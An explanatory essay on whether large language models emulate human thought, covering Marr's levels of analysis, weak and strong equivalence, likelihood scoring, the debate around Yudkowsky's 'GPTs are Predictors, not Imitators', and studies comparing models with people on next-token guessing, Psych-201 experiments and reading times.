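# Do language models emulate human thought, and how compactly can human thinking be modelled?

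## What does it mean to say that a language model emulates human thought?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models write much as people do, and psychologists increasingly use them in place of human participants in experiments. Researchers disagree about how far the likeness goes. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), some studies report close agreement between the models' responses and people's, while others report major divergences.

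A language model whose answers match people's perfectly might produce them through something like human thought, or through a process that no person uses. Models that predict people's choices also vary in size, from a handful of adjustable parameters to tens of billions. If the small ones predict well, human thinking may be simpler than it looks.

### From predicting text to predicting people

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network converts each token's number into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector based on the tokens before it. The vector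 for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and if "baseball" came earlier, the layers can remove the animal features. A final step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. The network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This method, called next-token prediction, needs no human labels, so developers can train on enormous amounts of text from the internet.

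A network that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on examples of requests and good responses, and then to produce the kinds of outputs that human raters prefer. They also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. None of this training is aimed at predicting what a person would do. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predict human responses somewhat worse than the base models they came from, so it matters which kind a study used.

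Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. In psychology, the data are records of experiments written out as text. In one transcript that Binz and colleagues reproduce, the participant had to press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not. The participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". A model fine-tuned on such transcripts learns to predict which key the person pressed, including the mistakes. The best-known example is Centaur, a base model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments.

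### Output, steps and hardware

"The model thinks as people do" can mean that its output matches theirs, that it reaches the output by the same steps, or that it has the same physical make-up. Writers often shift between these claims. The standard way to distinguish them comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

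The computational level describes what problem the device solves and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing and that the order in which goods reach the cashier will not change the total. The algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9. The implementation level describes the machinery. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, though the child uses neurons and the register uses transistors. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

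Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. The computational level is the training objective, next-token prediction. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that the network has learned, and the implementation level is the artificial neurons and the circuits they form. Engineers built the chips and can write down every multiplication that the network performs, but Keller and Eisenmann write that the models' capabilities keep surprising people who know all this. Training tunes billions of parameters automatically, and a list of multiplications does not reveal what procedure they carry out together.

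Brains and computer chips differ physically, but what matters here is whether a language model and a human thinker follow the same procedures. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn popularized two terms for this comparison. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also get there in the same way. The philosopher David Buller gives a more precise definition in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. He counts two procedures as strongly equivalent when they are weakly equivalent and every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, with the same transitions between them. If the first procedure goes from state $S_1$ to state $S_2$, the second goes from the counterpart of $S_1$ to the counterpart of $S_2$.

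Two ways of sorting cards illustrate the difference. Insertion sort takes cards from a pile one at a time and puts each into its place among the cards already in the hand. Merge sort splits the pile in half repeatedly until every pile holds a single card, then combines the piles two by two, always taking the lower of the two front cards. Given the cards 3, 1, 4, 2, both procedures return 1, 2, 3, 4. Insertion sort reaches a state in which 1, 3 and 4 are in order and the 2 is still in the pile. Merge sort never enters that state, because it puts the 2 and the 4 in order as a pair before combining them with the pair 1, 3. Since the two procedures return the same result through different intermediate states, they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

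The sorted cards alone don't show which procedure produced them, but counting or timing the steps might. If insertion sort compares each new card with the highest card in the hand first and works downwards, it makes 7 comparisons for eight cards already in order and 28 for eight cards in reverse order. Merge sort makes 12 in both cases. Pylyshyn (1984) contrasts the same two procedures in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, and draws a general test from such cases. If two systems run the same procedure, their effort must vary with the input in the same way. The total time is irrelevant, because a faster machine can run the same procedure in less time. Passing the test is necessary for strong equivalence, but Pylyshyn does not consider it sufficient.

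Psychologists have long applied this reasoning to people. In a 1966 experiment that Buller recounts, Saul Sternberg showed participants a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, asked whether a certain digit had been on it. Reaction times rose with the length of the list, which suggests that people check the remembered digits one at a time. The times did not depend on where in the list the digit stood, so people seem to scan to the end even after finding it, though stopping there would be more efficient. If so, a program that stopped early would give the same answers through a different process. Buller doubts that timing can settle such matters without help from neuroscience. He argues that it favours one procedure over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state.

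In the strict sense, a model emulates a person if the two are strongly equivalent, which means that they produce the same output in the same situation (a behavioural match) and reach it by the same steps (a process match). Whether the steps match depends partly on how finely one divides them. Pylyshyn allows a fixed run of operations in one program to count as a single operation in another if the amount of computation it takes does not change with the input, but he does not allow this for a loop that repeats more often when the input is longer. A process match therefore requires a counterpart in the mind for larger operations, such as looking up what happened the last time one chose a certain option, but not for each multiplication in a network.

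A model may also emulate people in one capacity but not in another. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) accepts that language models are useful as models of how people process language, since even GPT-2, a small and early one, predicts brain responses to sentences and the extra time readers spend when a sentence takes a surprising turn. But he denies that they are models of human thinking as a whole.

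Scientific models often predict a system's behaviour, sometimes very accurately, without reproducing the process behind it. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, cite the best Earth-centred models of the solar system, which predicted the motions of the planets to several significant figures. According to them, such a model can still capture real regularities while getting the mechanism wrong.

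### Scoring a prediction

Someone who faces the same pair of gambles twice may choose differently the second time, so a model that matches a person's behaviour has to match the probabilities of their choices. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every option. Researchers then take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose and reverse the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood, measured in nats, and lower is better. The score is 0 if the model gave the chosen option a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, and 4.605 if it gave 0.01.

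Suppose that a person made three choices, and that a model had given them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Choice | Probability given to what the person did | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Average per choice | | 0.646 |

Exponentiating the negative of the average turns it back into a probability, $e^{-0.646} \approx 0.524$. This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3. It is lower than their ordinary average of 0.567 because the logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily. If each choice was between two options, the model's score of 0.646 is slightly better than the 0.693 it would have got by giving each option a probability of 0.5.

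The score measures how well the model predicts the person's behaviour, right or wrong. In the word experiment, a model that gave a high probability to E at "seaplane" would have been correct about English but scored worse, because the person did not choose E. When a response runs to several tokens, Binz and colleagues add up the tokens' scores before averaging over responses. A score means little unless one knows how many options there were, since blind guessing among four gives 1.386, so scores from different collections of experiments are not comparable.

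In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), a small base model of 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.731 on this scale for a set of psychological tasks before fine-tuning on human choices, and 0.528 afterwards. These scores correspond to average probabilities of about 0.48 and 0.59.

A model can score well on its training data by memorising them, so researchers test it on data they kept out of training. They may hold out some participants but train the model on other people's data from the same experiments. Or they may hold out whole experiments, so that the model is tested on tasks for which it saw no data. New experiments are the harder test, and results on one kind of test do not carry over to the other. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models and compared them with the best base model in their study, which had 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuning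 on human choices. All fourteen beat it on held-out participants, but only three did on new experiments.

No model can reach a score of 0 on real people, because part of what they do is random. Imagine someone who picks the left-hand option 70 per cent of the time, with no pattern to it. The best possible model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 every time, and over many choices it scores 0.611 on average. A model that gives "left" 0.9 guesses the same option and scores 0.765, worse than a coin. The best attainable prediction is the noise ceiling. (On a scale where lower is better, it appears as a floor.)

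With real people the true probabilities are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling, often by training a large and flexible network on as much data as they can find. Oh and Gobet cite a team that used 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the game 4-in-a-row. The team used the network's score to estimate how much of the players' behaviour was predictable. The network also revealed failures in an existing cognitive model, built from stated psychological principles, that nobody could have spotted in the raw data. Such an estimate is provisional because a better network may predict more. Oh and Gobet trust their own models to estimate the ceiling only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

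### Compactness

A model is compact if it takes little information to specify, which is usually measured by counting its parameters. The language model Centaur has 70 billion parameters, while a simple cognitive model of learning may have two: how far a person revises an expectation after a surprise, and how reliably the person picks the option that seems better.

Parameter counts can be misleading because parameters can hold different amounts of information. Seventy billion parameters take up 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits each, but 280 billion at 4 bits each, the precision Centaur's makers used for the base model during fine-tuning. A single parameter with enough decimal places could encode every choice in a data set. Bits are therefore the better measure, and a full count would include the formula or program that uses the parameters.

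Whether a model emulates people does not depend on how compact it is. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, each fit into a few lines of code but work differently. A table listing all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten different cards, with the sorted hand for each, would return the same hands as these two programs, but it would be vastly larger than either and share no steps with them. Similarly, a model with 70 billion parameters may match people's choices through a process very different from theirs, and so may a network with a handful of units. A large model could also contain the human procedure along with much that is unrelated to it.

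## Does learning to predict human text require thinking like its writers?

A base model learns by predicting text that people wrote. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that we shouldn't expect such a model to think like a human writer or have a writer's limits. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) He observes that much of the text on the internet was easier to produce than it is to predict, and infers that predicting it is harder than being a human who writes it. He concludes that because the task is both harder than being human and different from it, it would be surprising if a model solved it by thinking as humans do.

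### Easy to write, hard to predict

Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the two primes. Suppose one line reads "3233, 53, 61". The writer picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them. A model that processes the line from left to right receives 3233 first and has to give a high probability to 53. If it divides by each prime in turn, it reaches 53 on the sixteenth division. For the line "62615533, 7907, 7919", the same method takes 999 divisions, while the writer still did one multiplication. With primes several hundred digits long, no publicly known method could factor the product in a useful time on existing computers, though a laptop can multiply the primes in an instant.

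The scoring rule rewards factoring. If each prime is a single token, a model that cannot factor but has learned that a two-digit prime follows 3233 might spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes. It would then score 3.04 on that token, while a model that can factor would score close to 0.

Hash functions are a more extreme case. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and cryptographers design it so that nobody can work back from the string to the text. Someone can easily produce a page of hashes, each followed by its original text, but a model would have to break the function to predict the text from the hash. Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The writer of a scientific paper's results section learned the results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict them. An essay may have taken days to revise, but a GPT has only a fixed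 number of layers in which to predict each token.

Even human mistakes are hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage. She has to foresee the errors but need not be prone to them herself. Her performance would match the person's behaviour but not the process behind it.

These examples show that a model that already predicted as well as any person could still improve its score by learning to factor. They do not show how far a real model will get. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program that wins a third of the time has done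 nothing impressive, because random play wins as often.

Other commenters disagreed about what the missing ceiling would mean in practice. The commenter titotal argued that a model trained on human chess games would mostly learn how people play, and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If records of chess games name the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor might play better than any human when prompted with the statement that White wins. Both can be right, because the training objective could permit superhuman play without being an efficient way to produce it.

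### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPTs' training task is harder than being an actual human. The most detailed objection came the next day from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Kulveit argues that part of what a human brain does is predict its own sensory input, and that nobody can do that perfectly either. A friend of his worked on the data in which physicists detected the Higgs boson, and for that job needed a mental model that predicted what detectors would register after huge numbers of particle collisions. Predicting sensory input perfectly would take as much understanding of the universe as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky's comparison sets perfect performance at predicting text against ordinary human performance at predicting sensory input.

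Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the GPTs' task. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed but found this uninformative, because people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does and GPT-4 would fail to function as a person. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can remember, but nobody concludes that phones are more intelligent than people.

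The same reply suggests that GPT-4's advantage is breadth. Its task is to model the writing of all humanity, which does not suit a single human mind. Similarly, a person would do worse than Amazon's recommendation system at suggesting products to each of a hundred million customers, but might do better for one customer whose tastes they had studied.

The narrower claim is enough to refute the belief that models trained on human text can't exceed human ability, but it gives little support to the conclusion about how models think. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that a conclusion about different thinking depends on whether the task is different, not on how hard it is.

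### Does a different task call for different thinking?

The difficulty of a task and the method used to do it can vary independently. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, but the method taught in school works for both. A pocket calculator does easy sums by a method that no child uses. Whether predicting text requires thinking like its writer depends on how the writer's procedure relates to the predictor's problem.

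The writer's procedure is useless for predicting the list of primes, because it starts from the numbers that the model has to find. In "17 + 25 = 42", the writer added two numbers that are already on the page, and a model that adds them will predict the answer. Training on text like this rewards a model for doing what the writer did.

Kulveit draws a similar distinction between random and systematic mistakes. Random mistakes are unpredictable, so trying to predict them would waste a model's limited resources. But he argues that the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that led to them. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one will write 52 − 27 = 35. A model could store the child's answers in a table, but it would need 4,005 entries to cover every subtraction of one two-digit number from a larger one,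 and the table would not help with three-digit numbers. The model could instead use the child's rule, which takes one line to state and covers every case.

In general, though, a model can predict a mind optimally without simulating it. Suppose that a person's true probability of producing $x$ in some situation is $p(x)$ and that the model gives it $q(x)$. The model's average score is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

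The term $H(p)$ is the noise ceiling, the part due to the person's own randomness. The term $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they are equal. For a person who picks the left-hand option 70 per cent of the time, $H(p)$ is 0.611. If the model predicts 90 per cent, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.154. The formula does not depend on how the person or the model arrived at the probabilities. If one person secretly rolls a ten-sided die and another's attention wanders, but their choices have the same probabilities, the same model is best for both.

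Training on text therefore aims at a behavioural match and rewards a process match only indirectly, when the human procedure is the most efficient way to get the probabilities right. Yudkowsky doubts that this happens often. Someone who predicts how a flint will break uses knowledge about flint without behaving like one. He also thinks that working out who is writing and what they have in mind is harder than producing their next word. Kulveit replies that a predictor with limited resources would not attempt the hardest inferences. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that can foresee which nonsense word someone will make up next. Kulveit expects a realistic system to recognise nonsense and put little effort into predicting it in detail.

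Kulveit concludes that whether a model thinks like a human depends on the limits and architecture of both, and on the data they predict. The model might converge on human ways of thinking, or it might predict people in a "highly non-human way".

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that GPTs are predictors and expects them to think in ways very unlike people. But he distinguishes two ways a predictor might become capable. It may do its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *via* predicting what a person would say. To test this, one could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the forecast reached through that reasoning is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.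 This would be a process match at the level of written reasoning, and it could hold even if the network produced each word in a way that no brain does.

### Models as simulators

Yudkowsky ends *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by denying that GPTs are "Simulators". The term comes from janus's 2022 essay *Simulators*, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes the essay's central passage. janus compares a language model to a law of physics. A physical law determines how objects will move, or with what probability, given their present state, and a language model determines the probability of each continuation given the text so far. Sampling one token after another is like running a physics simulation forward. Because a law is distinct from the objects that obey it, janus calls the model the simulator and the characters, arguments and events in its text "simulacra". A model can continue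 the speech of a genius or a fool without being either, just as the same physical law can govern both a rock and a person.

The essayist Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, describes ChatGPT as a model that plays a helpful assistant, and treats what the assistant says about itself as part of the performance. On this view, anyone looking for human thought in a chatbot has to decide whether to look in the network or in the character it plays.

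janus and Yudkowsky disagree less than their slogans suggest. The same commenter argues that sampling from a GPT counts as simulation precisely because the GPT is a predictive model. Cleo Nardo, whose article the commenter quotes, uses separate names: "Static GPT" for the network that turns a text into probabilities, and "Dynamic GPT" for what results when a program keeps feeding the network its own output. Yudkowsky's argument concerns the static network. janus describes the dynamic system, which may reason in steps that a human reader recognises while the network underneath does something else. And a simulation of how text unfolds need not simulate the brain that wrote it, just as a weather simulation can track pressure and temperature without tracking molecules.

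The simulator view also fits Kulveit's comparison with brains. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post that sets out mostly his ideas, treats both brains and simulators as generative models, which can produce the kind of data they have learned to predict. Many neuroscientists think the brain works this way, constantly predicting its input and correcting itself. But Kulveit points out in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models, unlike brains, lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. Someone who says something rude sees how the listener reacts, whereas a base model in training only continues text that others have already finished.

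Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to people who say that AI systems merely predict the next token and so do not really think, but his reply also bears on Yudkowsky's last step. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, partly by giving them brains that learn by predicting their senses. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or what a teacher will say next. Alexander argues that, in the same way, next-token prediction shaped the network, but the procedures inside it need not be about tokens.

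If Alexander is right, nobody can infer how a system thinks from the task that shaped it. This undermines both the claim that a next-token predictor cannot think and Yudkowsky's inference that a model with a non-human task probably has non-human thoughts. But Alexander's analogy does not show that the model's thoughts are human. He expects the algorithms of people and models to differ in some ways because they had to predict different things, and he allows that some of these differences may be important. Researchers can only find them by looking inside the models.

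### People against models at guessing the next token

Researchers can at least test whether people are good at predicting text. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where each player guessed the tokens of a random passage one at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. The passages came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The 60 players, who were paid $30 an hour, were staff and advisers of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research and members of a Facebook group. Together they made 18,530 guesses.

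The players were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data. (*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier account of the experiment, gives 49 per cent.) GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

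Part of the gap may arise because the text was split into tokens, some of which are only parts of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 per cent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because people had struggled with word fragments or because the filter had also removed rare names, which models predict better than people do.

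Counting correct guesses ignores how sure the guesser was, while models learn to give a probability to every token. No player could state 50,000 probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues used a second game to estimate the one that matters, the probability that people give to the true token $y$. The 54 players of this game saw a text and two candidates for the next token. They said how likely each was to be the true one, choosing from eleven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Their answers give the ratio $r(x,y)$ of the probability of a candidate $x$ to that of $y$. Since all the probabilities must add up to 1, the human probability of $y$ is

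$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a language has only three tokens, and players consider the two wrong ones half and a quarter as likely as the right one, $y$. The ratios, including 1 for $y$ itself, add up to 1.75, so the players' probability for $y$ is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. For a real vocabulary, the team used the language model GPT-2 small to pick the most likely candidates, and estimated the full sum from a sample of these.

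They used these probabilities to compute perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing blindly among 20 tokens. People's measured perplexity was higher than every model's in the comparison, including a two-layer toy model's. This result is less secure than the first because the method assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating probabilities, even about things they understand. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that this last weakness may partly explain the high figure.

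Models the size of GPT-2 predict text better than people do, even though GPT-2 wrote much less coherently. Prediction requires a probability for every plausible continuation, whereas writing requires only one reasonable continuation. For example, someone who wants to say that the weather was bad can write "awful" without knowing how likely "terrible", "dreadful" or a comma would have been.

Models and people are not even weakly equivalent at next-token prediction, so models do not emulate human token prediction. The result does not show how a model reasons through an argument, or that models and people predict by different kinds of steps. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may predict tokens better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

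Guessing tokens on a website is also artificial, but people predict words whenever they read, and they read predictable words faster. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews how well models' probabilities account for reading times. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also accounted better for reading times, but from around 2022 the relationship reversed. The newer models assign high probability to words that slow readers down, such as "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of".

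Oh and Linzen attribute this ability, which far exceeds that of ordinary readers, to data and memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also remember a passage after seeing it a few times. Within a text, most models can access tens of thousands of earlier words without their memory of those words fading. When a passage is repeated, models give its words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage exactly.

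Text prediction alone cannot explain this ability. Older programs that predict each word from counts of what followed the previous one to four words have the same task but far less skill. Language models trained on less text also fit people's reading times better, even though the task is the same. This supports Kulveit's view that a system's limits and architecture matter more than the difficulty of its task. Giving a next-token predictor a more human-like memory might make it predict more like a person.

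### Training without human text to copy

The argument so far concerns models that learn only from human text, but current assistants and reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and a person or a program scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. If the task is to factor 3233, a program can multiply the proposed factors and check the result. The model doesn't need a human solution to copy, and making human mistakes doesn't raise its score.

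Training a model to predict human text and training it to answer correctly can favour different methods. Suppose people solve a type of problem by method A 95 per cent of the time and by method B otherwise, while a model carries out A correctly 60 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent of the time. Text prediction trains the model to choose each method as often as people do, so it gets 61.5 per cent of the problems right. Reinforcement learning on correct answers makes B more and more probable, until the model almost always uses it and gets nearly 90 per cent right. The model has then become more accurate by choosing methods less as people do. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which limits this change, but the training still rewards correct answers rather than human choices.

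When human raters score a model's responses, the training goal is more closely tied to people, but it still isn't to imitate them. Raters reward what they would like to receive, which may be more patient and better organised than what they would write themselves. This may partly explain Binz and colleagues' finding that post-trained models predict human responses somewhat worse than base models do.

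Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the case for expecting emulation, even without Yudkowsky's premise about how hard text is to predict. The reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* considered the question of a GPT trained only on human text already academic in 2024, because developers were adding reinforcement learning and machine-generated data. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's abilities harder to trace. If a reasoning model solves a problem that most people can't, the steps may come from human solutions in its training text, from trial and error, or from a combination of the two that no person has tried.

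But reinforcement learning does not have to make a model's thinking less human. It starts from a network that has already learned from human text, and it reinforces attempts that this network produced. If human steps work well, as they often do in arithmetic or logic, training can strengthen them, and Christiano's "via" would then describe the model better than before. People also learn from success and failure, and a model scored on its own attempts gets, during training, some of the feedback from action that Kulveit found missing in models that only predict text.

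## How closely does the behaviour of language models match that of people?

The broadest test so far of how well language models match human behaviour uses Psych-201, a collection of psychological experiments in text form. Binz and colleagues gathered it through a public call for researchers to contribute their data. It covers 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, and is 3.5 times the size of its predecessor, Psych-101. The tasks include judging which of two patches is brighter, choosing between lotteries, spotting phishing emails and deciding whom a self-driving car should spare.

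Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they did. In the experiment where participants judge whether words exist, one line reads "seaplane You press R", with double angle brackets around the R. The brackets mark the participant's responses, and only those responses count towards the model's score. When the model reaches "seaplane", it has already processed the instructions and the participant's earlier answers, so its prediction can reflect that this person sometimes makes mistakes.

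The best score, 1.557, came from Qwen2.5-72B, a base model with 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. This means the model gave an average probability of about 0.21 to what people did. Random guessing between two options would give 0.5, but many of the tasks allow far more than two responses. In one, participants wrote down whatever word came to mind. Binz and colleagues do not report a noise ceiling for the collection, so we cannot tell from the score how far the best model is from the best possible prediction, and comparisons between models are more informative.

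### What post-training does to the match

Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the fully open Olmo 3. The base model predicted people's behaviour better in almost every pairing, regardless of model size or the purpose of the post-training.

They measured the difference as an effect size, Cohen's $d$. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely individual scores are spread:

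$$d = \frac{\text{average score after post-training} - \text{average score before}}{s}$$

Suppose that in an experiment the base model scores 0.60 on average and the post-trained model 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then $d$ is 0.03/0.30, or 0.1. A positive value means that post-training made the predictions worse. Binz and colleagues calculated $d$ for each experiment and then averaged the results, which makes it possible to combine experiments scored on very different scales.

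The average effect size $d$ was 0.11 for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, 0.14 for reasoning training, and 0.07 for training that lets a model process images. By the usual convention in psychology, even 0.2 is a small effect. If the scores before and after post-training followed bell curves of the same width, a $d$ of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model 54 per cent of the time. Post-training therefore makes the match only slightly worse, but it does so very consistently.

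When Binz and colleagues put the transcripts into each model's own chat format instead of plain text, the instruction-tuned models did even worse. This suggests that the plain-text test wasn't unfair to the post-trained models, even though developers train them on conversations in a special format.

Another possible explanation is that post-training makes models more deterministic, so that they put nearly all their probability on one response while people vary. Such overconfidence worsens the negative log-likelihood but doesn't change accuracy, which is how often the model's most probable option is the one the person chose. For the person who picks the left-hand option 70 per cent of the time, a model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and one that gives it 0.9 are both right 70 per cent of the time. If determinism were the whole explanation, post-trained models should therefore be at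 least as accurate as base models. Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the post-trained models were less accurate too. Post-training must therefore sometimes change which response is most probable, though greater determinism may still account for part of the gap.

The gap appeared in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. They suggest that base models do well in psycholinguistics because they are models of human language, and that post-training pulls them away from that purpose. In reasoning, people rely on shortcuts that lead to typical mistakes. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although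 the answer is 5. A base model can learn this mistake from human text, while reasoning training rewards the correct answer. Earlier studies that Binz and colleagues cite fit this explanation: human-like biases found in early language models disappeared in later ones with more post-training. But Binz and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by varying the training of a single model.

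Further training can also improve the match if its goal is to predict people. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on tasks that were new to it, by an average $d$ of 0.28.

### Predicting a particular person

A model could predict what people in general will do without being able to tell one person from another. Researchers often try to overcome this by describing the person in the prompt, which is called persona induction. Psych-201 made a large-scale test of this technique possible because many of its transcripts come with information about the participant. Binz and colleagues put this information before the transcript as a short interview. For example, the interviewer asks the participant's age and the participant answers 35. Where the data allowed, the interview also covered gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses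 and questionnaire results.

Including descriptions of the participants made almost no difference to prediction, with effects ranging from a $d$ of −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02 (slightly better). The details may have been irrelevant to most of the tasks, so Binz and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the experiments on development, in which people of different ages are known to behave differently. The descriptions still didn't help. Part of the reason may be that the participant's earlier responses, which are already in the model's input, are more informative than their age or nationality.

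Giving models much richer descriptions of people has also had limited success. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) discusses 19 studies of "digital twins", language models that each received more than 500 survey answers from one person. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the twins' responses and those of their human counterparts was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins did only modestly better than a model with no information about the individual.

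Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a model could pass for a particular person in conversation. They gave a language model access to ten years of private messages by one member of their team. Twenty of that person's friends and colleagues then chatted with the model and the real person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. Thirteen were right, but if all twenty had been guessing, the number right would be at least this far from ten about a quarter of the time, so the experiment was too small to show whether the friends could tell the difference. In a similar study they describe, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. The imitations failed with acquaintances but did much better with strangers, who can only judge whether a message sounds like something a person would write.

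### Reading times

The responses in Psych-201 are mostly choices and judgements that people had time to consider. Reading times measure a faster response. Psycholinguists record how long a reader's eyes rest on each word and compare this with the word's surprisal, which is the negative log of the probability that a language model assigns to the word given the words before it.

According to *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), many studies in various languages have found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. If reading time rises by 10 milliseconds per nat, halving a word's probability adds 0.693 nats and so about 7 milliseconds, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

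Since around 2022, better text predictors have fitted people's reading times worse, as Oh and Linzen's review noted. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) showed this with five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family on two collections of reading times. Reading times predicted from the larger models were too short for names and too long for small grammatical words such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suspected that the models had memorised sequences from their training text.

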